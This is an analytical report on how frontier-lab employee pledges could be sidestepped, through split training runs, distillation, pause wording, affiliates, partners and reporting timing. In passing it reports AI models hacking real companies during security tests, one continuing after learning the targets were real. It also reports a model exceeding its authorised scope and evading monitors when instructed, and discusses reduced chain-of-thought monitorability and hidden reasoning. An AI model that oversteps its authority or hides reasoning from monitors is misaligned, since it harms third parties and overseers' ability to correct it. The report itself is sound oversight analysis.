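Signatories can check a lab's reported total of training operations against the number of chips it used and how long they ran. Suppose a lab reports 0.9 × 10^27 operations. It has 200,000 chips that can each perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and training keeps them at 40% of capacity. Together they perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second and need about 65 days to reach the reported total. If the logs show the same chips training the same model for 130 days, the reported total omits some of the training.

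### What California and the EU add together

California's SB 53 covers the two-stage example by counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer toward its threshold. Under the same rule, the sample pledge would count 1.8 × 10^27.

California's legislature had earlier passed a weaker rule in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 operations. A developer could apparently have started below that line and fine-tuned past it without the law applying. A pledge that counted fine-tuning the same way would miss the two-stage example, because the first run stopped at 0.9 × 10^27.

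The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under its preamble, this includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes). A lab that released a model at 0.9 × 10^27 operations and kept training it could argue that the words "prior to deployment" exclude the later training. But the Commission's guidelines treat anything a developer does to its model after the large first run as part of the same model's life, so a later update does not start a new count.

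The guidelines have a separate rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rough test, such a company takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP, a company could add 0.25 × 10^27 and stay below the limit of 0.3 × 10^27, although the finished model's total would be 1.15 × 10^27. The rule determines who is responsible, so a lab that does all its own training can't use it to shrink the total.

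### The $10,000 report

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone who wants to deposit $18,000 without a report might make two deposits of $9,000. If the bank knows that one person made both deposits on the same business day, it has to add them together and file the report. Breaking up transactions to evade the report is also a crime, known as structuring, even if the money came from a legal source.

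Purpose can be hard to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it had to report cash transactions over $10,000, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was itself illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that a defendant meant to avoid the report, so a shop that deposits $9,000 a day because that is what it takes in commits no crime.

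For a pledge, adding up the parts of a split training run works better than relying on the lab's purpose in splitting it. Signatories would struggle to show why a lab stopped its first run at 0.9 × 10^27, just as an economist would struggle to show why one French firm has 49 employees. They can add a second run of 0.9 × 10^27 to the first without knowing the motive. The bank's rule covers only one business day, however, and a pledge that added up training "within six months" would give a lab a reason to wait seven. The total should therefore include all of a model's training, however long it takes.

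*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among cloud providers to avoid oversight. If compute is counted per model, the total includes the parts run at each provider, although signatories would need to know about them.

### Getting the same model from less training

Adding up the compute from every stage does not help if the lab really uses less of it and still gets a model as capable as the one signatories feared. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways this could happen. Their figures date from December 2024, when no known model had passed 10^26 operations. Part of their legal analysis is out of date because it concerns a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

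| Route | Estimate as of December 2024 | Proposed fix | The fix at a 10^27 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general gain from about 14.4% extra compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute | A 0.9 × 10^27 model may have up to 0.135 × 10^27 uncounted |
| Reuse, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if its teacher is over the line, or lower the line tenfold | 10^26 for reused models |
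| Model expansion | 20–76% less compute | Lower the line to a half or a fifth | 5 × 10^26 or 2 × 10^26 for expanded models |
| More computation at use | About 100 times less training for 100–1,000 times more computation per request | Convert the extra use into training compute and add it | A 10^25 model with that much extra use counts as 10^27 |

**Fine-tuning.** A developer can take a model below the threshold and train it further on general material, which amounts to continuing the first run under another name. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to catch this without counting the small adjustments that thousands of people make to published models. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that produces a detectable general improvement. They measured improvement by the fall in a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Loss varies by about 1% between otherwise similar runs,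 so they required a 2% fall. In the data they used, loss is roughly proportional to compute^(−0.15), so a 2% fall needs 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute. They rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

A lab that knew the rule could stop at 14%, but it would gain little, since even a model just under 10^27 could end up with at most 1.15 × 10^27. The bigger weakness is that fine-tuning with little compute sometimes helps a great deal. The paper mentions a method that drastically improved some results with 0.1–1% of the original compute. It also says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, but that does not fit a model like Grok 4, whose post-training the 15% rule would easily catch.

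In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos combine this with two related methods from RL and estimate a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold. Their examples vary widely. One set of distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, while a model called MiniMA used 50 times less compute than its teacher. Some of the other examples compare the sizes of the models rather than the compute used to train them.

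Newer results also suggest that distillation can be powerful. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems on a US mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size with large-scale RL, that model solved 47%. DeepSeek ran this comparison itself, in one subject, and it doesn't show how much compute distillation saves in general.

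The hardest case for the sample pledge is what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher. Suppose a lab trains a 5-trillion-parameter teacher with 5 × 10^27 FLOP and never releases it. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens of training material, which takes 2 × (5 × 10^12) × 10^13 = 10^26 FLOP. The lab uses another 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a student on that material and sells the student. Even if signatories count the compute used to produce the synthetic data, as the EU does, the student's total is only 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

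Either proposed fix would cover this student. Covering every student of a large teacher goes too far, because it would include a tiny phone model that only corrects spelling. Lowering the line to 10^26 for distilled models would exclude that model. It might miss a capable student if distillation cut its training compute by much more than tenfold, but it fits the purpose of the pledge better.

Signatories can also argue that if "deploys" includes use inside the company, the lab deployed the teacher by using it to write training material, so the student's size doesn't matter. Labs still have a strong ordinary reason to distill models, since customers want them to be fast and cheap to run.

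In **model expansion**, a developer trains a small model, copies its parameters into part of a larger one, and trains the combination. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. In one experiment, the expanded models needed about half the usual compute, and training the small model took 1% of the total.

A model that would normally need 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP would still be over the line with a 20% saving, at 1.28 × 10^27. A 50% saving would bring it under the line, at 0.8 × 10^27, and the top estimate of 76% would bring it down to about 0.38 × 10^27. But the experiments used BERT, GPT-2 and other models that are tiny by current standards, and the 76% came from an image model, so the savings may not carry over to a run near 10^27 FLOP.

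A lab can also train a weaker model and use more computation on each request, for instance by generating many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training computation. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where much larger increases have continued to help.

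They doubted that developers would use this route to avoid a threshold, because it makes every request more expensive. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved answer costs between $1 and $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but a lab might be willing to pay it for a difficult research problem. Their estimate also predates most of the reasoning models that companies now sell, which routinely use more computation on harder questions.

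Their fix is hard to use in a pledge. A lab can increase computation per request after release without training anything, and the conversion rate differs between tasks. To work out the excess, an employee would first have to know how much computation the model "should" use.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings. The savings may also overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate what a lab could achieve. To avoid such arithmetic, an early draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A similar clause in the sample pledge would cover a capable student model or an expanded model without a conversion table. But it would also replace a total that people can calculate with a judgement about benchmarks,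 on which 150 signatories would have to agree.

### When the name of the work decides

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, but they described the paused work differently. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused "deployment-focused" RL training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused "higher-risk" RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a practice setting, such as a simulated computer network, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. In late September, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model.

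Suppose signatories had promised to stop work if their lab broke a pause it had announced. A team then starts an RL run that trains one of the lab's newest models to program with a code editor, and calls the run research.

| Stated scope of the pause | Does it cover the run? |
|---|---|
| "Deployment-focused" RL training | Not if the team is right that the run is research |
| "Higher-risk" RL environments | It depends on how the lab classifies the practice setting |
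| Training, evaluation and inference with tool use, "defined broadly" | Yes, if the model counts as one of the most capable |

"Deployment-focused" describes the purpose of a training run, so the pause would cover a run meant for customers but not a research run that used the same data, chips and model. If the research run turned out well, the lab could still put the result into a product later. As worded, such a pause would not have applied to the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did hold back other work, including its largest planned RL run, which stayed on hold until 28 August.

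A risk label depends on a classification that can change for good or bad reasons. Engineers might move a practice network to a lower category after disconnecting it from the internet, which would make it safer. They might also move it without changing the network. Signatories could tell the difference only if they saw both the old classification and what the engineers had altered.

OpenAI's later description is better suited to a pledge because it names activities, and employees can see whether a model is using tools. It still doesn't cover a run in which the model only predicts text, and "most capable" would let a lab continue with a slightly older model. But a lab has good reason to keep a pause narrow, because if all training and evaluation stopped, its safety researchers could not test whether a repair had worked.

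Names also matter when a lab shelves a model's release. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company reportedly kept the base model, the product of the first large run, for further training.

If employees had drawn their line at releasing "GPT-6.1 Astra", OpenAI could respect it and still release a descendant of the same base model under another name. That descendant might be what the employees feared or the repaired version they had hoped for. Astra's tendency to exceed its authority could have come from post-training, in which case discarding the base model would waste an expensive training run. Training the base further is the obvious way to try to fix the problem.

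A count that follows the base model still works if the lab renames the model. Suppose the base took 0.7 × 10^27 and the shelved version added 0.2 × 10^27. If the lab goes back to the base and uses 0.4 × 10^27 to train a replacement, the replacement's total is 1.1 × 10^27. This excludes the shelved version's 0.2 × 10^27 because the replacement did not inherit that training. If the lab started from the shelved version instead, the total would be 1.3 × 10^27. Signatories would therefore need to know which saved copy the team started from.

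### A line against hidden reasoning

Some employees and researchers want a red line based on a model's design, whatever its size. Current models write out intermediate steps in a chain of thought that people and monitoring software can read. Investigators relied heavily on these chains of thought to work out what the Hugging Face agents had been doing. According to Hindustan Times, Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a proposal by August 2026 for companies to agree not to pursue designs that prevent humans from seeing the chain of thought. The proposal resembled an earlier draft by Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

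On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible. Understanding AI describes the technique, recurrent depth, as a form of looping. A conventional model passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. With recurrent depth, information also goes from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model does more computation before writing each token. A model that loops through 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while using less memory.

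Labs have a clear commercial motive for using the method. It can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" and said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Yet OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation, as quoted by Understanding AI, "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from the scratchpad what a model is doing.

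Experts disagree on the cause of the decrease. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) blames more complex working environments, models that are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and models that have become much smarter without writing anything down. He doesn't list architecture. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, also attributed the decrease to growing intelligence, not "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

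Whether Astra crosses a line against hidden reasoning depends on the line's wording. If employees had ruled out any looped model, Astra would have crossed the line, assuming the reports of recurrent depth are right. If they had allowed up to twice the depth of GPT-4, Astra would have been within the limit, according to Pachocki's figure. If they had ruled out any substantial loss of monitorability, OpenAI's own documentation would be strong evidence of a breach, whatever caused the loss.

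Gizmodo reports that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" but that the company did not explain how it might define that limit. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could evade its monitors mostly in tests that instructed it to, and that overall it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. These findings offer some reassurance about how Astra behaves now, but signatories worried about the next design would still have no number to hold the company to.

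### Measuring depth before training

Redwood Research proposes a measure that could supply the number. It follows the longest chain of calculation that a model can complete without passing through readable text. For a standard model, the depth is roughly:

layers × (4 × log₂ of the model's width + log₂ of the text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token inside a layer. Take an invented model with 120 layers, a width of 16,384 and room for 1,048,576 tokens. The logarithms are 14 and 20, so the depth is 120 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 11,160.

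If the lab replaces the 120 layers with 60 that run twice, the depth is still 11,160. A ban on "looped" models would be a poor line because the new model can do no more hidden work than the old one. If the 60 layers run eight times, the depth rises to 44,640. No openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised to find a closed one at more than twice that. A limit of 34,000 would therefore permit running the layers twice but forbid running them eight times. A model that took 1,000 hidden reasoning steps before writing anything would have a depth of about 11 million.

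Signatories could apply such a limit before training starts, because it depends on the design and the planned settings. A compute total is final only after training ends, when the lab has a strong incentive to use the model it has paid for.

The measure also tries to block a workaround in which a lab could make a model write words that merely encode its internal numbers, so that the scratchpad looked readable but meant something else. Redwood Research doesn't count such text as readable if developers changed or trained the model to use it that way.

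The definition leaves other gaps, some deliberate. A lab can use ordinary post-training to push a model towards very short or garbled notes without changing its depth. A shallow student model might inherit some of a deep teacher's dangers, so companies would also need to disclose the use of such a teacher. The definition also gives DeepSeek's V4 Pro a high depth because of calculations that add very little work, which Redwood Research considers a flaw.

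An online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, considers testing the outcome instead. ("Neuralese" is reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of words.) The opening post proposes that labs use a model internally only if it cannot complete difficult acts of sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after researchers have tried to bring out its best performance. If the model fails this test, the lab can improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. Because the rule applies however the model reasons, it covers short notes, loops and methods nobody has thought of yet.

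A participant objected that the argument would come too late. By the time anyone can run the test, people have spent months on the model and will be tempted to dispute the method, or to add a little fine-tuning and declare the problem fixed. Undoing a design means paying for the run again. The tests also cover only the kinds of sabotage that researchers have thought to look for. The proposer replied that clear evidence of harm makes it easier to get a design withdrawn.

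Employees writing a pledge could use both a limit on depth and a monitoring test. They can check the limit while stopping is still easy, and the test catches what the limit misses. The objection about late tests is especially serious for a pledge because the people who built the model may be among the 200 who have to vote.

### Who gets to see the design

Signatories can apply a limit on depth only if someone tells them about the architecture, which labs guard closely. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's investigators examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

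The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels, although his job was to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said he was authorised to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Wang said OpenAI told her she had opened an executive's email. She said she still had access from an earlier recruiting task, had asked the company to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes.

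In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI again denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what their open letter described, but didn't say what the breach was. The company told reporters that Signal was not an approved channel, that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

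thezvi, who sympathises with the researchers, accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons that it can't easily publish. On the principle, the two sides hardly disagree. The researchers asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, and the company said it agreed that this required an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI". Both could sign that sentence and still disagree about whether the next model's loops were acceptable.

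OpenAI may yet adopt something more exact. Pachocki told reporters in September that the company had been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards", according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), companies would publish a policy on such designs and regularly report the depth of their models. The reports would include internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, so a lab could not avoid disclosing such a prototype's depth by keeping it in-house.

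Under that proposal, evaluators might not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees and give them a way to report that a figure is false. This would work only if employees felt safe talking to the evaluators, and Korbak says that former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to.

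## Can the work be moved to an affiliate, a partner or another company?

The counting methods in the previous section assume that one company trains a model and then releases it. Similarly, only "the lab" can set off the sample pledge's trigger, and the signatories have not defined which companies that term covers. A lab could have another company train the model, release it, or both, without changing the size of the training run or the release date.

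A lab could move the work to a subsidiary or sister company, a partner that sells the model, or a contractor that trains or tests it. The work could also move to a company that hires most of the lab's staff and licenses its technology without buying the lab. Companies already use these arrangements for commercial reasons, and there is no public evidence that a lab has chosen one to get around its own employees.

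### Companies in the same group

A lab that looks like one employer may consist of several legal entities. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, a March 2025 decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes OpenAI's structure at the time. OpenAI, Inc. was a nonprofit, and a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, developed and supplied the models. A pledge that named "OpenAI, Inc." would have applied to the nonprofit instead of the subsidiary that developed the models.

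Google's staff could run into the same problem. Google DeepMind develops Gemini, but Google agreed to the 2026 Pentagon contract. If DeepMind employees had promised to stop work if "Google DeepMind" sold to the military, a manager could have said that DeepMind never made such a sale. Few signatories would accept that answer, since Google and DeepMind belong to the same group.

Lawmakers usually deal with corporate groups through an affiliate clause. California's SB 53 places its stricter duties on a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates include the developer's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies. If a subsidiary with $20 million in revenue trains a frontier model and its parent has $5 billion in revenue, the stricter duties apply to the subsidiary.

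But SB 53 counts affiliates only when adding up a developer's revenue. The developer is still whoever trained the model, so a subsidiary's training run doesn't count as its parent's. Signatories who copied the affiliate clause would have to extend it to cover the companies' conduct as well as their revenue.

### A partner that sells the model

Microsoft and OpenAI are the best-documented case of a partner offering what a lab's own rules seemed to forbid. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until January 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure.

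In June 2023, Microsoft opened GPT-4 and GPT-3 to Azure's US government customers, including the Defense Department. Data Center Knowledge reported that a Defense Department centre that collects and shares military research planned to experiment with the models. That October, a Microsoft employee gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar. On one slide, the employee suggested using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to make pictures for training battle management systems, software that helps commanders coordinate artillery, airstrikes and troops.

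*Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (The Intercept, 2024) reports that Microsoft said it had pitched this use of DALL-E but had not begun the work. OpenAI said it had no part in the presentation and had sold no tools to the Defense Department. Microsoft also said that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract.

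If the work can be moved this way, OpenAI could keep its ban while military customers got its models from another company. The evidence shows little beyond that possibility. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon used DALL-E for battle management, and an experiment at a research library might not count as "warfare".

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy in January 2024, though it still prohibited using its service to develop weapons or injure people. It said it wanted clearer rules and hoped to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a national security project. By 2026 it was contracting with the Pentagon directly.

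Microsoft had an advantage as a seller because it already had government customers and a cloud service built to US security standards. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), Azure OpenAI Service could be used with government data of any classification by April 2025. A lab without a partner would have needed years of work on security approvals to sell to the same agencies.

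Suppose a lab bound by the sample pledge trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and only its partner offers the model to customers. If "deploys" means what it does in California law, the lab deployed the model by making it available to the partner, which is a third party, and the same reading covers most reselling.

A long-standing licence makes the case harder. The CMA found that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and that both companies could independently sell products based on it, subject to some restrictions. Under such a licence, the partner may be entitled to each new model as soon as it exists. The lab's managers could truthfully say that they did not decide to release this one. Signatories could reply that when the managers decided to train the model, they knew the partner would be able to sell it.

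### A contractor that runs the tests

Accidents in 2026 show how hard it can be to assign an act to one company, even when nobody was trying to avoid a rule. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran exercises for Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in which models had to break into fictional targets, but models from all four companies broke into real ones.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Irregular's explanation that, through human error, a fictional company's name matched a real internet domain and some test environments were connected to the internet. In one run in May, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's system. In two other runs, it used login details it found in public code repositories.

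A Meta spokesperson attributed a similar breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that its models had reached the systems of three organisations. Irregular did not dispute that its test environment was at fault, and said it had fixed the problem.

The labs' account is credible, since four customers had trouble with the same contractor. But a bad environment can't explain why models behaved differently inside it. Google said that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies it had reached as real. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Claude continued after a similar discovery, although Anthropic said its models had misidentified the real systems as part of the exercise. The comparison is rough because the tests were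 not identical and each lab was describing its own model. Still, how a model reacts when a test goes wrong depends on how the lab trained it.

The contracts may not settle who is responsible either. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that customers typically agree on targets, excluded systems and stopping conditions, but often cannot inspect the tester's own infrastructure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), addresses organisations that train agents as well as those that evaluate them, so both a lab and its contractor would be expected to prepare for such an incident.

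Labs have good reasons to use outside testers, who bring specialist skills and some independence. The sample pledge depends on an outside tester. Most signatories would not want to stop work because a contractor chose an unlucky name for a fictional company. They might want to if a lab routinely gave its riskiest work to contractors and then attributed every accident to them.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

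In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the entire team of the AI start-up Inflection, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, without buying the company. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. For a transition period, Microsoft lent some of the former employees back to help Inflection keep running.

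The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) considered whether the hiring was a merger. Microsoft argued that it had only acquired "bare assets", which any company can get by recruiting staff and buying licences. Each employee had chosen individually whether to move, and the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting. Inflection still owned its products and could license its technology to others. Microsoft said it needed the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued.

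The CMA looked at the substance of the deal instead of its legal form. It found that Microsoft had obtained more than it could have got by hiring people and buying assets separately, and that part of Inflection's business was continuing inside Microsoft. Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how, established projects and ways of working, and the CMA thought acquiring the core team would have been enough even without the licence.

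The deal counted as a merger, but the CMA cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor with a very small share of UK chatbot traffic. Signatories could likewise ask separately whether a partner's project is really the lab's own work and whether it is harmful, since it may be the lab's own work and still be harmless.

Microsoft gave a plausible commercial reason for not buying Inflection outright. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one or its users. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" but that some also suggested other motives, which the published decision leaves out.

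The CMA's investigation began on 16 July and ended on 4 September, more than five months after the announcement (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). Like the US mergers below the notification threshold, the deal had taken effect before an authority ruled on it.

A similar deal could weaken a pledge much faster than ordinary staff turnover. If another company hired 30 of the 200 signatories at once, the chance of a stoppage would fall from 97% to less than 1%, under the first section's turnover assumptions. If 51 left, a stoppage would be impossible. A rival that wanted good researchers might cause this without knowing about the pledge.

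### Where the law draws the boundary

Under US merger-notification rules, one company controls another if it holds at least half of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the partnership closes. A lab with 49% of a partner company's voting shares and the right to appoint three of its seven directors therefore does not control it.

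UK merger law sets a much lower threshold, "material influence" over a company's policy. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found material influence in Amazon's investment in Deliveroo, a stake of only 16%, but not in Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows why it matters whether an affiliate clause tests for control or material influence. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had materially influenced OpenAI since 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion, but did not control its commercial policy. There was no "bright line" between material influence and control, so the CMA weighed Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of computing power, and its rights to OpenAI's technology. In the Inflection case, material influence had been enough for the CMA to count ChatGPT among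 Microsoft's activities. An affiliate clause based on control would have treated Microsoft and OpenAI as separate.

The EU's AI Act defines the "provider" of a general-purpose model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A lab that pays a contractor to train a model and then sells it as its own is therefore the provider. Under the one-third rule described in the previous section, a company that modifies somebody else's model can also become the provider of the modified version.

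That rule could leave a gap in a pledge. Suppose a lab trains a model with 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP and passes it to a partner, which trains it with another 0.4 × 10^27 and releases it. Because the partner added more than a third of the original compute, it becomes the provider of the resulting 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP model. The lab can say that it never deployed anything over the line, and the partner's employees never signed the pledge.

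| Rule | Test | A partner in which the lab holds 30% of the votes and appoints no directors |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 revenue test | Control, with no fixed percentage | Separate, unless the lab controls it in some other way |
| US merger notification | Half of the votes or half of the board | Separate |
| UK merger control | Material influence over policy | Possibly linked |
| EU AI Act | Who develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it | The partner is the provider if it does both |

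### A partner trains the model with the lab's people

Suppose the partner in the table trains a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, using the lab's code. Of the 50 engineers on the project, 40 are on secondment from the lab, which lends them out but still employs them. The lab pays 60% of the cost and will receive 40% of the revenue and a copy of the weights (the model's trained parameters). The partner releases the model under its own name, and no outside evaluator has reported on it.

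Read literally, the sample pledge doesn't apply if only the partner deploys the model. If the lab later offers the same model to its own customers, the trigger applies no matter who trained it, because the lab has then deployed "a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP".

Control over the decision should matter most for the partner's release. If the contract lets the lab veto or delay a release, the lab chose to let it go ahead. A lab can also have practical control without a veto. Here, it could have halted the project by recalling 40 of the 50 engineers.

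The next test should be where the staff and code came from. The CMA's reasoning about Inflection applies well here. If the same people are continuing the same project with the same tools, a new company name changes little. Signatories can also check this more easily than most facts, since they will notice which colleagues have left. Two advisers from the lab on a team of 50 engineers would be ordinary help, but if 40 of the 50 came from the lab, the project would be largely the lab's.

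Access to the weights is harder to interpret. A lab that gets them before anyone else, or on special terms, has obtained the model it was supposed to hold back and may use it internally or to train a smaller model. But anyone can download the weights of an open model, so having a copy does not by itself make a company responsible for the release.

Funding and revenue are weaker evidence. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's investment of billions did not give it control of OpenAI, and a company that licenses out its technology normally expects a share of the sales. Funding is stronger evidence when it pays for a particular training run to the lab's specification, because the lab then looks like a customer ordering a model. Ownership of the computers is very weak evidence. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power for years, but OpenAI still developed its models.

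On these facts, the release should count as the lab's act, mainly because of the 40 engineers and the lab's power to withdraw them. If the lab had only provided money and licensed some older code, the release should not count as its act.

Without an agreed test, though, doubt about the actor could be enough to prevent a stoppage. In the first section's example, a stoppage was almost certain when each signatory had a 0.95 probability of being satisfied on each of the trigger's four parts. If that probability falls to 0.8 for the actor and stays at 0.95 for the other three parts, the chance of reaching 150 votes is only 3%.

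### Pressure on a company that doesn't employ the signatories

Even if 150 signatories agree that the release was really the lab's, their stoppage hurts the lab but not necessarily the partner. The partner has the weights and can keep serving customers while the lab's research stops. In the Inflection case, the CMA observed that AI technology soon becomes obsolete without a team to develop it, so the partner would eventually need the lab's engineers, but perhaps not within sixty days.

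The seconded engineers have much more power while training is under way. They still work for the lab, and "capabilities work" plausibly includes what they do for the partner. If 30 of the 40 had signed and refused to continue, the training run might stall. But the sample pledge isn't triggered until deployment, when the partner needs them less. If they had resigned and joined the partner instead, as Inflection's staff joined Microsoft, the lab's pledge would no longer cover them.

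Signatories could try to recruit the partner's employees, though that would take time and they may not share the signatories' concerns. US labour law also limits when unions can strike one employer to make it stop doing business with another, which could matter if the signatories organised as a union.

The signatories would mostly have to press their own managers to recall staff, withhold new code or use a contractual veto. The lab could influence the release only if it had kept the rights to do these things. Otherwise, it could not end the stoppage by meeting the signatories' demand.

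## Can a lab choose when the line is crossed, or when employees learn of it?

A lab can also use timing to reduce its employees' influence over a release, without involving a partner. The sample pledge compares the day the lab deploys a model with the day the evaluator reports. The lab sets the deployment date and can influence when the evaluator reports. The pledge also measures the safeguards against a standard that the lab can rewrite beforehand.

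A lab could change the standard before anyone breaches it, or delay finding that a model has reached a threshold. It could tell staff about an act only once it is hard to undo. It could move in steps so small that no single date marks the crossing. OpenAI and Anthropic did things resembling each of these in 2025 and 2026, and gave ordinary explanations for most of them. No public evidence shows that either company chose its timing to thwart its employees.

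### Banks on the last day of the quarter

Regulators limit how much banks can borrow relative to their capital, the money that absorbs losses first. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and holds $100 billion of assets for 89 days of a 90-day quarter. On the last day, which is the reporting date, it cuts its assets to $80 billion, and the next day it builds them up again. Its capital is 5% of its assets on the reporting date but averages only about 4% over the quarter.

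Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, looked for this behaviour in a US market where banks borrow short-term cash against securities. Many foreign banks reported their leverage on the last day of the quarter, while US banks reported an average. If the reporting date mattered, the foreign banks' borrowing should fall at the end of each quarter and then recover. Using confidential daily data, Munyan found that they cut their borrowing at quarter-end by an average of about $170 billion, roughly a tenth of the market.

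An evaluator's visit could have the same effect as a reporting date. A lab might monitor every action its agents take during the visit and only a sample afterwards, perhaps because full monitoring is expensive. The evaluator's report would then be accurate only for the days of the visit. Signatories could use a check similar to Munyan's and compare monitoring logs from the visit with logs from ordinary weeks.

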